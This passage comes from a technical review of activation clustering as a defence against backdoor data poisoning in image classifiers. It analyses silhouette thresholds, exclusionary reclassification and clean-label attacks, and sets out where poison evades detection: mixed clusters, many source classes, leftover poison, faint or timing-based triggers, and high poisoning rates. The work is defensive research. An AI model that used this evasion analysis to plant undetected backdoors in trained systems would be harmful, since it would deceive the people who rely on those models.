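Experiments in *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a rival detector, fit this prediction. They include ten attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with 400 poisoned images added to a target class of 800. That makes α one third, for which the formula gives 0.11. Three further attacks used German traffic signs. The table shows how often the silhouette test flagged poisoned and clean classes when the trigger was a small square, as in *BadNets*:

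| Threshold | ImageNet: poisoned flagged | ImageNet: clean flagged | Traffic signs: poisoned flagged | Traffic signs: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51.0% | 38.4% | 100% | 59.5% |
| 0.11 | 48.0% | 31.1% | 66.7% | 44.8% |
| 0.12 | 8.0% | 19.5% | 66.7% | 32.4% |
| 0.13 | 5.0% | 15.8% | 60.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.14 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 26.7% | 24.5% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 18.8% |

No threshold in the range that Chen and colleagues suggest worked on either dataset. On ImageNet, the detection rate fell from 48% to 8% when the threshold rose from 0.11 to 0.12, just above the calculated score. At 0.12 and 0.13, the test flagged clean classes more than twice as often as poisoned ones. On the traffic signs, a threshold of 0.10 caught every poisoned class, but its false-alarm rate implies that it would also flag about 25 of the other 42 classes.

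### High scores without poison

If α is small and k-means still isolates the poison, the silhouette score should be high. The formula gives 0.36 for α = 4% and 0.61 for α = 1%. Any small, well-separated group should also score high, even if it is harmless.

The unpoisoned malware class in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, which split 4/96, seems to contain such a group. Its silhouette score was between 0.34 and 0.36, almost exactly the calculated value and higher than the score of any poisoned class in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The poison was in the class of benign apps, where it made up 0.1% of the examples and kept its correct labels. That class scored between 0.11 and 0.13 in both the three clean networks and the three poisoned ones, so a threshold of 0.15 would have flagged only the unpoisoned malware class.

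Combining the test with the size rule doesn't help here, because a small, distinct group passes both. A defender who sees a score of 0.35 can be fairly sure the class contains a separate group, but needs other methods to identify it.

The score of the benign apps varied between training runs, differing by up to 0.02 among the three clean networks. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, poison raised the score of the 2s and of the speed-limit signs by the same amount, 0.02. Comparing each class with a clean version of itself, as they recommend when trusted data exist, would therefore not reliably have detected the poison in those two classes.

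### Thresholds depend on how the activations are reduced

A threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 makes sense only for about ten whitened dimensions. With two, only one other direction dilutes the difference between the clusters, and the same calculation gives a clean class a score of 0.28. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) tested activation clustering with two principal components on three networks poisoned with a trigger hidden in the frequencies of the image. All ten classes in each network scored between 0.31 and 0.36, so the usual threshold would have flagged every class. The paper instead compares the classes with one another and concludes that the test failed because none stood out.

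Leaving out the whitening also changes the scale of the scores. In ten dimensions with equal spread σ, poison at a distance of 10σ scores about 0.59 whatever the value of α, because whitening no longer shrinks the gap. The test would be much more sensitive, and heavy poisoning would no longer lower the score. But a clean class that is three times as wide in one direction as in the other nine scores 0.28 without whitening, so the defender can no longer expect clean classes to score alike. A defender who switches from FastICA to plain PCA has to choose a new threshold.

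Other papers report quite different scores and thresholds. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) measured how well the poisoned and clean examples of a target class separate under eight attacks, using the best convolutional layer for each, and found scores from 0.38 to 0.54. These scores are for the true division between poisoned and clean examples, which a defender doesn't know, rather than a split found by k-means. *FL-PBM* (2026), a defence for networks that many devices train jointly, accepts a split only if its score is above 0.9. By the formula above, perfectly isolated poison in ten whitened dimensions would reach 0.9 only if it made up less than about 0.06% of the class.

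### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, tried the silhouette test on a different problem. They searched 56 networks that other people had trained on ordinary data for patterns that would nonetheless work as triggers, and found 315. One patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made an ImageNet network assign 93.8% of 50,000 validation images to a single class.

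One test of whether activation clustering could detect images with a trigger compared the silhouette scores of sets of clean validation images with those of sets that also contained triggered images. It covered 20 ImageNet networks and two kinds of trigger, one that changes a limited number of pixels and one that alters the style of the whole picture. The scores of the clean and mixed sets overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones, so no threshold could have separated them.

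This is weaker evidence against activation clustering than it may seem, because the networks had never trained on the triggers and the training set contained no poison to remove. Tao and colleagues explain that their triggers exploit features the network had already learned from normal data, so the altered images produce much the same activations as genuine members of the class. The experiment tests whether the silhouette score can screen incoming images for triggers, which Chen and colleagues did not design it to do.

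## Exclusionary reclassification

Cluster size and silhouette score depend only on how a class's activations are arranged, so they can't distinguish a small, compact cluster of poisoned examples from one of clean pickup-truck examples. Exclusionary reclassification (ExRe) adds evidence by training a second network without the suspect cluster and checking how that network classifies the cluster's members.

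### How the test works

Chen and colleagues test a suspect cluster as follows:

1. Remove its examples from the training set.
2. Train a new network on everything else.
3. Classify the removed examples with the new network.
4. Count l, the number assigned to their own label, and p, the number assigned to the most common other class.
5. Call the cluster poison if l/p is below a threshold T, and take that other class as the source class.

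The recommended threshold is T = 1, so a cluster counts as poisoned whenever l is smaller than p. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Using Exclusionary Reclassification*, IBM's patent application for the test (Angel, Chen and Ludwig, 2021), compares the two counts directly.

Suppose the removed cluster contains every stop sign with a sticker, all of which the attacker labelled "speed limit". Nothing in the remaining data links stickers to speed limits, and the rest of each image looks like a stop sign, so the new network should classify most of the removed images as stop signs. If the cluster instead contains genuine speed-limit signs, the network can learn to recognise them from the speed-limit signs still in the training set.

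Here is an invented example with 1,000 removed examples in each case, all labelled "speed limit":

| New network's prediction | Poisoned cluster | Clean cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 10 | 900 |
| Stop sign | 930 | 30 |
| Warning sign | 40 | 60 |
| Any other sign | 20 | 10 |
| **ExRe score (l/p)** | **10/930 = 0.01** | **900/60 = 15** |

A cluster can pass as clean even if the network assigns most of its examples to other classes. If the network assigned 400 of the 1,000 examples in a speed-limit cluster to speed limits and 150 to each of four other classes, the score would be 400/150, or about 2.7, and the cluster would pass with 60% of its examples assigned to other classes.

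### Results on twenty clusters

Chen and colleagues applied the test to the ten classes from the previous sections, with and without poison. The percentages show how the new network classified the removed examples:

| Class | Poisoned: source class | Poisoned: own label | Poisoned: score | Clean: own label | Clean: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0 | 90% | 1% | 0.01 | 96% | 15.18 |
| MNIST 1 | 98% | 0% | 0 | 91% | 8.92 |
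| MNIST 2 | 98% | 1% | 0.01 | 97% | 8.35 |
| MNIST 3 | 94% | 1% | 0.01 | 89% | 6.49 |
| MNIST 4 | 92% | 0% | 0 | 86% | 15.47 |
| MNIST 5 | 97% | 0% | 0 | 57% | 9.4 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 90% | 5% | 0.01 | 62% | 23.74 |
| LISA speed limits | 45% | 0% | 0.13 | 75% | 3.54 |
| LISA warning signs | 99% | 1% | 0 | 100% | 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 95% | 5% | 0.01 | 100% | 315.5 |

The poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 classifies all twenty correctly. The size rule could match this only with a threshold chosen in hindsight, and the silhouette test couldn't match it. Chen and colleagues therefore judged exclusionary reclassification the best of their tests.

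Identifying the source class worked less well on the speed-limit signs. The new network classified only 45% of the removed stop signs as stop signs, so it must have classified the other 55% as restriction, warning and yield signs. It had not been trained on signs with stickers, so its response to them is hard to predict. If it had put more than 45% in one of those three classes, the test would still have detected the poison but identified the wrong source class.

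### Scores that contradict the percentages

Some of these scores are inconsistent with the reported percentages. The poisoned speed-limit cluster has a score of 0.13, but 0% of its examples were assigned to their own label and 45% to stop signs. Even if the 0% was rounded down, l/p can't exceed about 0.01. Chen and colleagues' AAAI workshop version has the same figures as the preprint.

A similar check works for the clean clusters. If 96% of the removed 0s were assigned to their own label, the most common other class got at most the remaining 4%, so the score must be at least 21 after allowing for rounding. The printed score is 15.18. In all, nine of the twenty scores are impossible given the percentages:

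| Cluster | Printed score | Score implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0.01 | at least 0.05 |
| Poisoned speed limits | 0.13 | at most 0.01 |
| Poisoned film reviews | 0.01 | at least 0.05 |
| Clean 0 | 15.18 | at least 21 |
| Clean 1 | 8.92 | at least 9.5 |
| Clean 2 | 8.35 | at least 27 |
| Clean 3 | 6.49 | at least 7.7 |
| Clean 7, 8 and 9 merged | 23.74 | at most 11.7 |
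| Clean warning signs | 5.83 | at least 199 |

The scores and percentages may come from different training runs. The verdicts are the same whichever are correct, because the percentages alone also put every poisoned cluster below 1 and every clean one above it. But the margin could be narrower based on the percentages. For example, 57% of the clean 5s were assigned to their own label, and if the other 43% all went to a single other digit, the score would be 1.3 instead of 9.4.

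### A clean subgroup that the new network has never seen

The test assumes that the examples left in a class resemble the ones removed. If k-means puts all the pickups in a "truck" class into one cluster, removing that cluster leaves only lorries, and the new network may well classify the pickups as cars. If it classifies 400 of 1,000 pickups as trucks and 550 as cars, the score is 400/550, or 0.73, and the defender would wrongly conclude that someone had relabelled cars as trucks.

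This example is invented, but the measurements show signs of the problem. The four clean classes whose removed examples were least often assigned to their own label (5s, the merged digits, speed limits and 4s) are also the four that k-means split most unevenly, with less than 40% of the class in the smaller cluster. In the other six, at least 89% of the removed examples were assigned to their own label. An uneven split may often mean that k-means has separated a natural subgroup, which the new network then classifies less accurately. Ten classes are too few to be sure, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which of the two clusters they removed.

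If the pattern holds, the clean clusters that the size rule wrongly flags for retesting would also be the ones that exclusionary reclassification is most likely to get wrong. However, all four passed, including the merged digits, where k-means may have removed most of one digit.

Accidental labelling errors can also produce a low score. If a worker labelled a batch of stop signs as speed limits and k-means isolated them, the new network would probably classify them as stop signs. The low score would be a good reason to distrust those labels, but not to infer a backdoor. Because the test detects labels that don't fit the examples, it can miss poisoned examples with correct labels. *Jigsaw Puzzle* left it out for this reason when testing a clean-label attack.

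### Mixed clusters and many source classes

K-means doesn't always separate poisoned from clean examples. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the two are often not clearly separable. The survey by Guo and colleagues gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. A removed cluster may then contain many clean examples, which raise l.

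How many it takes to hide the poison depends on the number of source classes. Let L be the share of the removed examples that the new network assigns to their own label, and suppose the rest divide evenly among K source classes. The most common of these gets a share of (1 − L)/K, so

l/p = KL / (1 − L).

With T = 1, the test calls the cluster poison only if L is less than 1/(K + 1):

| Source classes (K) | L must be below |
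|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

An earlier calculation showed that when poisoned examples are barely far enough from clean ones for k-means to find them, nearly half of the "poison" cluster can be clean. Exclusionary reclassification would only just detect such a cluster if the poison came from one class, and would miss it if the poison came equally from two.

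Even a cluster containing only poison could score much closer to the limit of 1 than any poisoned cluster did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In Tamang's experiments, an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network assigned 3.9% of triggered images to the target class. If the new network did the same with a cluster of poison from the nine other classes, each of those classes would get about a tenth of the examples and the score would be about 0.4.

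The test caught both of Angel and colleagues' attacks with several sources, on the merged digits and the warning signs, but those clusters were almost pure, with L at 5% and 1%. They describe the method as robust however many sources the poison has. The calculation suggests that it isn't robust for mixed clusters, and two attacks with at most three sources are too little evidence to decide.

Catching clusters with L up to 50% and nine sources would require raising the threshold T to 9, but five of the ten clean clusters have printed scores below 9 and would then be misclassified as poison. A simpler remedy might be to call a cluster poison if the new network assigns fewer than half of its examples to their own label, however the rest are distributed. By the printed percentages, this rule would also have sorted all twenty clusters correctly, though the clean 5s would have passed only narrowly,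 at 57%.

The test also identifies only one source class, even when the poison comes from several. If it comes equally from three, a defender who relabels all the poisoned examples with the identified class will give two thirds of them the wrong label.

### Poison left in the training set

The patent application treats the data left after removal as legitimate. If some poison remains in that data, the new network can learn the backdoor again and assign the removed poison to the target class, which makes the removed poison look clean.

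Removing the examples that activation clustering flags can still leave much of the poison in the training set. *RPP* (2026) found that the method caught 97.8% of the poisoned examples in a *BadNets* attack, but only 51.2% with ISSBA, which uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image, and 23.1% with WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

A small number of poisoned images left in the training set can be enough for a poisoned cluster to pass as clean. If a defender removed 424 of the 471 poisoned images in Tamang's heaviest X-ray attack, 47 would remain, as many as in the lightest attack, where the backdoor worked on 98.9% of triggered images. If it worked about as often on the removed images, their score would be about 90, and the cluster would pass easily even though every image in it was poisoned. This is an inference from the measured attack success rates, because Tamang didn't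 run exclusionary reclassification.

With nine source classes, the poison can escape detection even if the backdoor works poorly. According to the table above, it escapes once the new network assigns more than a tenth of the poisoned examples to the target class.

Some backdoors, including the one on LISA, need more poison than that, so a few leftover stop signs in LISA would probably do no harm. Chen and colleagues' clusters were nearly perfect and left almost no poison behind, so the published results don't show how much leftover poison the test can tolerate.

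### The cost of retraining

Chen and colleagues' digit network took 80 epochs, or passes through the data, to train from scratch. Testing the smaller cluster of each digit separately would take ten more runs of roughly that length, and testing both clusters would take twenty. With 1,000 classes, testing both clusters of every class would require training 2,000 networks.

Chen and colleagues' description allows defenders to save time by removing clusters from several classes at once. One extra run could then test the smaller cluster of every class. But if the clean classes split like those ten, this would remove about 40% of the clean data and probably make the new network less accurate. The defender also can't remove both clusters of a class at once. No remaining example would have that label, so l would be zero and both clusters would look like poison.

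Testing only the smaller cluster is risky when poison makes up more than half of a class, because the smaller cluster is then the clean one. With that cluster removed, the new network would learn the target class entirely from poisoned examples. It might assign the clean examples to some other class, and the test would then mark them as poisoned and leave the actual poison in the training set.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox limits the computation by rechecking only clusters that a faster rule has already marked as suspicious. If a cluster still looks suspicious, the toolbox records the suspected source class and relabels the examples. Rechecking can clear false alarms, but it can't find poison that the faster rule missed. When half of the CIFAR-10 target class was poisoned, for instance, Tamang's size rule flagged no clusters, so there would have been nothing to recheck. The toolbox's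 "smaller" rule avoids this problem by marking one cluster in every class, but then every class needs a recheck.

The toolbox added exclusionary reclassification well after it added activation clustering, according to the release notes for Trusted-AI's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.11.0*. Researchers using earlier versions had to write the test themselves, which may partly explain why published comparisons usually rely on the rules that need less computation.

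Another IBM patent, *Automatically determining whether an activation cluster contains poisonous data* (2022), avoids retraining. It compares the median activation of a cluster with the medians of its own class and of every other class, and labels the cluster as poisoned if another class is at least as close as its own. Like exclusionary reclassification, this method relies on poison resembling its source class, but it measures the resemblance in a network that has learned the backdoor. The trigger may already have moved the poison close to the target class in that network, as Granziol observed on CIFAR-10, and the method could then mistake the cluster for clean data.

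## Clean-label attacks

Exclusionary reclassification and IBM's median test both look for examples that resemble a class other than the one on their label. A clean-label attack may contain none, because the attacker alters only images that belong to the target class. The attacker doesn't need access to the labels. As Guo and colleagues note in their survey, the victim does the labelling, so anyone who can get photographs into a dataset could attempt such an attack.

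### Three families

The simplest clean-label attack adds a small trigger to some images of the target class and changes nothing else, but it mostly fails. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can learn to recognise a bird from the rest of the photograph, so training does little to link the trigger to the label.

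*A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption Without Label Poisoning* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduces an attack that other researchers call SIG. It uses a trigger too strong for the model to ignore: a pattern laid over the whole image, such as a gradual change in brightness or a series of waves.

Turner and colleagues instead weaken the image's normal features. They change each photograph slightly, so that a person still sees a bird but a network has trouble recognising one. They then add the trigger, which becomes the easiest cue to learn. With 75 such images, or 1.5% of the class, the attack worked more than half the time for half of the CIFAR-10 classes.

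*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) introduced the third family, feature collision. To make the network misclassify one particular test input, the attacker alters a few images of the target class so that their activations nearly match that input's. A network trained to assign those images to the target class tends to assign the test input there too. Because the attack has no trigger, it isn't strictly a backdoor.

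The poisoned fraction varies widely. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), attacks with weakened images that made up 25% of the target class succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, poisoned half of a CIFAR-10 class and reached success rates of 93.9% with SIG and 98.4% with weakened images. The last two columns below apply the earlier separation formulas to these fractions.

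| Attack | Poisoned fraction of the class (α) | Gap needed without whitening | Gap needed with whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colliding image among 5,000 | 0.02% | 56σ | 94s |
| Weakened images, Turner and colleagues | 1.5% | 6.6σ | 11s |
| Weakened images, *HaS-Nets* | 25% | 1.8σ | 3.1s |
| SIG or weakened images, Xu and colleagues | 50% | 1.6σ | 2.6s |

K-means has no realistic chance of isolating a single colliding image. Such an image imitates an input from another class, so it should lie about as far from the clean examples as that class does. The near-perfect results on MNIST suggested a gap of about seven spreads for poison from other classes, far below the 56 needed to isolate one image.

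A clean-label attacker also can't poison more examples than the target class contains, which is 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes but only 1% of one with a hundred. This limit may help explain why the three clean-label attacks that Xu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 succeeded only 38.3% of the time on average. When Turner and colleagues reached the limit by altering every image in a class, the network relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified that class's ordinary test images, which any routine accuracy check would reveal.

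### What remains of the assumption

Activation clustering assumes that the network classifies poisoned and clean examples for different reasons, and that this difference shows in the activations and is larger than the natural variation within the class.

The first premise can hold even when every label is correct. Turner and colleagues tracked the training loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the label. The loss on their poisoned images was about the same as on clean ones, and often much lower. When the trigger was removed from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The network was therefore classifying the poisoned images mainly by the trigger and the clean images by their content.

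There is also some evidence for the second premise. Xu and colleagues found that images poisoned by three clean-label attacks had unusually low loss after only five passes through the data. For examples with the same label, the loss depends only on the last hidden layer's activations, so a consistent difference in loss requires a difference in activations. The difference in activations needn't be large, however, and it may shrink later in training as the loss on clean examples falls too.

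The third premise is the weakest. In a dirty-label attack, two things can separate the poison from the clean examples: the content of the source class and the trigger. Suppose the content moves the activations by D, the trigger moves them by V, and the two directions are at right angles. Then the gap is

Δ = √(D² + V²).

In a clean-label attack that leaves the image's content intact, D is zero and the gap is only V. For example, if D = 6σ and V = 3σ in a dirty-label attack, the gap is 6.7σ, compared with 3σ in the clean-label attack. By the formula for unwhitened data, k-means could isolate the dirty-label poison down to an α of about 1.4%, but the clean-label poison only down to 7.7%. These distances are invented, and real content and trigger features may not be at right angles, as the calculation assumes.

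Weakened images are an intermediate case. A person sees a bird, but the image may activate features of another class, which restores part of D. Turner and colleagues weaken images in two ways and suggest that these features explain why one works better than the other. Small distortions computed to mislead a network add features of a wrong class, which the trigger then has to outweigh, whereas blending an image towards another class mostly makes it blurry. The activations produced by the more effective version may therefore resemble those of a dirty-label attack.

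### Cluster size and silhouette score

Even when k-means isolates clean-label poison, the size rule can miss it because successful attacks often poison a large share of the target class. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can exceed the usual 35% limit by altering just over 1,750 of the target class's 5,000 images. A dirty-label attacker must add almost 2,700 images because each addition enlarges the class, whereas altering images in place leaves class sizes unchanged.

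The silhouette test has the same problem, since even perfectly isolated poison scores only about 0.10 when it makes up half the class. At α = 1.5% the formula gives about 0.53, far above any suggested threshold, but only if the poison lies far enough away for k-means to find it.

### Reclassifying images with correct labels

Even if k-means isolates the poisoned images, such as birds with a wave pattern laid over them, the defender may still keep them. The defender trains a new network without that cluster, so it learns from the ordinary birds that remain. If it then recognises most of the removed images as birds by their content, the cluster passes as clean because its labels are correct.

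Xu and colleagues designed their defence around this difference. To find false labels, they compare each label with the prediction of CLIP, a network trained on many images and their captions. This is much like exclusionary reclassification with a ready-made second network. To find clean-label poison, they separately flag examples on which the suspect network has unusually low loss. Their full defence, which also retrains the network, reduced the success rate of all three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% or less.

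Exclusionary reclassification might still flag weakened images. Turner and colleagues computed their distortions on a separate network, but the images were still hard for the victim's network. The attack also worked, though less well, when the separate network had a different architecture and trained on different photographs. So a defender's new network would probably struggle with the same images. If it classified most of them as frogs, the score would fall below 1 and the defender would discover the poison.

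The outcome depends on which classes the new network assigns to the misclassified images. Distortions that only push an image away from its correct class could scatter the cluster over several other classes. If the misclassified images spread evenly over nine other classes, the cluster passes once the network classifies more than a tenth of its members correctly. The attacker can also distort each image less, which should make it easier to classify correctly, and poison more images.

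Relabelling the poisoned images could also do harm, even if the test correctly flags them. The test would report frogs as the source class although none of the images shows a frog. A defender who then relabelled the images with that class, as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does, would give false labels to correctly labelled images that all carry the trigger. This would turn the clean-label attack into a dirty-label attack with frogs as the new target class.

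A very strong overlay could also make the removed images unrecognisable, and the test might flag them for that reason. If a colliding image also resembled the attacker's chosen input in the new network, that network would probably misclassify the image. But k-means would have left it in a cluster with thousands of clean examples, so a single misclassification would hardly change that cluster's score.

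All of this is inference from how the attacks work.

### Higher average scores than on dirty labels

The results in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* seem to contradict the argument so far, because activation clustering has a higher average AUC on clean-label attacks than on dirty-label ones. On MNIST, it averaged 0.785 on a clean-label attack with a 3×3-pixel trigger and 0.728 on a dirty-label attack with the same trigger. On clothing images with a clean-label ramp trigger, it reached 0.900.

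The averages cover different amounts of poison, which largely explains the reversal. Breaking the results down by α gives a different picture:

| α | MNIST, dirty-label AUC | MNIST, clean-label AUC | Clothing, clean-label AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | – | – |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | – | – |
| 6.9% | – | 0.533 | 0.618 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.528 | 0.513 |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 0.610 | 0.940 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.746 | 1.000 |
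| 25.8% | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 45.0% | – | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | – | – |

Guo and colleagues counted only attacks that worked. Dirty-label attacks worked with less poison than clean-label attacks needed, so the dirty-label average includes very low poison rates, where clustering does badly. It also includes a row with poison at 55% of the class, while the clean-label rows stop at 45%. The AUC at 55% is almost zero, which lowers the mean of the listed dirty-label values from 0.84 to 0.74.

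At the five values of α that appear in both MNIST columns, the mean AUC is 0.94 for dirty labels and 0.76 for clean ones. The difference is especially large at α = 13.4%, where the AUC is 0.958 for dirty labels and 0.610 for clean ones, although the trigger is the same. This would be expected if poisoned examples are harder to separate from clean ones when they lack source-class content. The comparison is not quite even, because the clean-label attack succeeded for only three to five of the ten digits, and those digits may have been unusually easy or hard to cluster.

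A defender can also miss the poison when the AUC is high. With the threshold that Guo and colleagues set on clean data, the size rule detected none of the clean-label poison on MNIST when α was 13.4% or less. It detected 38.4% at α = 18.6%, 92.9% at 25.8%, 31.5% at 35.9% and none at 45%. The rule is therefore useful over an even narrower range of α than for dirty labels.

K-means seems to cause many of the misses at low α. At an α of 6.9%, activation clustering did barely better than guessing, but Guo and colleagues' own detector, which groups the activations by density, caught 95.2% of the poison on the same task. The poison was therefore distinguishable from the clean digits, but splitting each class in two did not separate them.

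The clothing results are better than the digit results, probably because of the trigger. Guo and colleagues made the brightness ramp more than six times as strong as in their dirty-label digit experiments. A pattern strong enough for the network to learn may also produce a wide gap in the activations, and a fainter one may not plant the backdoor at all. This helps the defender against the first family of attacks, but less against attacks that use weakened images, where the trigger can be fainter. Turner and colleagues' attack still worked with a much less visible trigger once they poisoned at least 6% of the class.

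### Other direct tests

Surveys tend to recommend activation-based filters for attacks other than clean-label ones. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call them effective against many dirty-label attacks and visible patches. The few direct tests on clean-label attacks have produced conflicting results.

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) report the most favourable result for activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*. They attacked a class of German traffic signs with weakened images and a small coloured sticker, and concluded that activation clustering detects this poison well. Their own method, which replaces the activations with maps of the pixels that each prediction depends on, did consistently better. The good result for activation clustering fits the idea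 that weakened images carry features of another class. But they assume that the defender already knows which class is suspicious, so they test only the split into two clusters and not the decision whether a class is poisoned. Their attacker was also well informed, and weakened the images using a network with the same architecture and training setup as the victim's.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* reports the opposite. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned (half of the target class), activation clustering found none of the poisoned images from SIG or from CTRL, an attack whose trigger varies from image to image. In the CTRL test, it also flagged 9.9% of the clean images, about 4,700.

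These two zeros probably have different causes. SIG's poison stands out in the activations, since Tang and colleagues' detector from *Demon in the Variant* found 99.5% of it. Activation clustering more likely missed it because the method assumes that poison forms a small cluster, and here α = 50%. It also found nothing in most of the dirty-label attacks in the same comparison, possibly because of the high poisoning rate, according to the paper. With CTRL, Tang and colleagues' detector found nothing either, and the paper reports that the poisoned and clean images are not separated in activation space. Activation clustering appears to fail on CTRL because it relies on that separation, and no choice of threshold would fix this.

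*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, July 2026) tests activation clustering on data other than ordinary images. The attack targets spiking neural networks, whose units send pulses over time instead of producing a single number. The inputs are recordings from event cameras, which log each change in a pixel's brightness as it happens. The trigger changes only the timing of these events. Its most abrupt form squeezes a whole recording into one short burst, but every pixel still registers the same number of events and every label stays correct.

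Riaño and colleagues closely followed the standard recipe, with ten components from FastICA, two-cluster k-means, and a silhouette threshold of 0.10. They averaged each unit's activity over time to get one activation per unit. The table compares their method with the spectral method of Tran and colleagues on the burst trigger, across three datasets and two types of network. Each figure is the share of poisoned examples caught with at most 1% false positives.

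| Dataset and network | Activation clustering | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0% | 100% |
| Hand gestures, convolutional | 0% | 100% |
| The other four combinations | 0% | not reliable |

A limit of 1% is strict for a method that flags whole clusters. Another trigger, which moves events towards the start of the recording, had average detection rates of 33% and 67% in two settings. Each setting had three training runs, so clustering probably found all the poison in one or two runs and none in the rest. Riaño and colleagues don't count either result as a detection.

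The digit result is the most informative. Poison made up about 16.5% of the examples the defender clustered, close to the range where activation clustering usually does best. The spectral method found all of it, so the averaged activations still contained a clear trace of the trigger. Clustering may have missed the poison because whitening removes the extra variance that the spectral method relies on, but Riaño and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

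Inspecting the inputs worked much better. A simple detector that measures how events are distributed over time caught all the poison from both these triggers in all six settings. However, Riaño and colleagues chose its measurements with such triggers in mind, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the measured values unchanged.

The attack also gives reason to doubt that clean-label poisoning needs a large share of the class. With the burst trigger, altering 59 recordings, or 1% of the target class, gave a 100% success rate on the digits. On a harder dataset of ten kinds of object, altering nine recordings gave 84%. However, in the main experiments on that dataset, which used ten times as much poison, accuracy on clean recordings fell noticeably.

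## Tests by other groups on dirty-label attacks

Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering for dirty-label attacks, and in their own experiments k-means separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. Other groups have had mixed results. When the method misses such an attack, either the poisoned and clean activations overlap too much for k-means to separate them, or k-means separates them but the test that follows wrongly classifies the class as clean. A better test can fix only the second problem. Researchers can find out which problem occurred by running k-means on the known target class and checking what the clusters contain.

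### A slightly brighter pixel

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, tested activation clustering with a trigger that people can't see. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, slightly brightened the same pixel in each, and labelled them as birds. That made α, the poisoned share of the bird class, about 17%. They applied activation clustering only to the bird class and always removed whichever cluster held more of the poison, two advantages that no real defender has.

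The brightness change in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1. The published false positive rates cover all ten classes, so the table shows them as shares of the clean bird images instead.

| Change in brightness | Poison removed | Clean birds removed | Share of the removed cluster that was poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 62% | 57% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 69% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.30 | 74% | 37% | 29% |
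| 0.35 | 85% | 34% | 33% |
| 0.40 | 85% | 36% | 32% |

With the faintest trigger, the removed cluster was barely richer in poison than the class as a whole, and even with the brightest trigger, two thirds of the cluster was clean. The clustering had failed to separate poisoned from clean examples, and none of the usual tests could have corrected this. The smaller cluster always held at least 42% of the class, so a 35% size limit would have flagged nothing. Exclusionary reclassification would probably have classed the cluster as clean too, because a new network should recognise most of the clean birds in it.

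Miller and colleagues report that the poisoned examples lay close together but were surrounded by clean ones. By the earlier calculation for whitened data, poison at this α must lie about 3.5 times its own spread from the clean examples before k-means separates it from them.

The activations still contained enough information to find the poison. The same experiment tested cluster impurity, a detector that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis introduced in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers* (2019). It keeps all the activations instead of reducing them to ten dimensions, fits as many bell-shaped clusters to each class as the data seem to require, and then blurs the images in each cluster. Blurring tends to destroy a faint trigger, so if the network's predictions change for many of a cluster's images, the cluster is probably poison. Cluster impurity caught at least 96% of the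 poison at every brightness and flagged at most 0.4% of the clean images.

The trigger in these experiments was unusually hard to detect. Tran and colleagues had set pixels to a fixed colour instead of brightening them, and activation clustering did well when Miller and colleagues repeated those attacks.

### The same poison in four networks

The defender's choice of which network to train also affects the result. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis created 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 from six faint triggers, including a chessboard pattern over the whole image, a small cross and four altered pixels. They used each trigger in three attacks, with poison from one, three or nine source classes. The poison made up 9% to 11% of the target class in every attack, so differences in α can't explain the results.

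They tested the six attacks with three source classes on four networks. The wide and compact ResNets have the same number of layers, but the last group of layers has 512 filters in the wide one and 64 in the compact one. They again gave activation clustering the target class, and this time it removed the smaller cluster. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six attacks.

| Network | Poison caught | Clean target images flagged | Attacks with no false positives |
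|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 92.6% | 4.5% | 5 of 6 |
| Compact ResNet | 75.3% | 28.5% | 1 of 6 |
| DenseNet | 74.5% | 22.8% | 2 of 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 65.4% | 24.9% | 0 of 6 |

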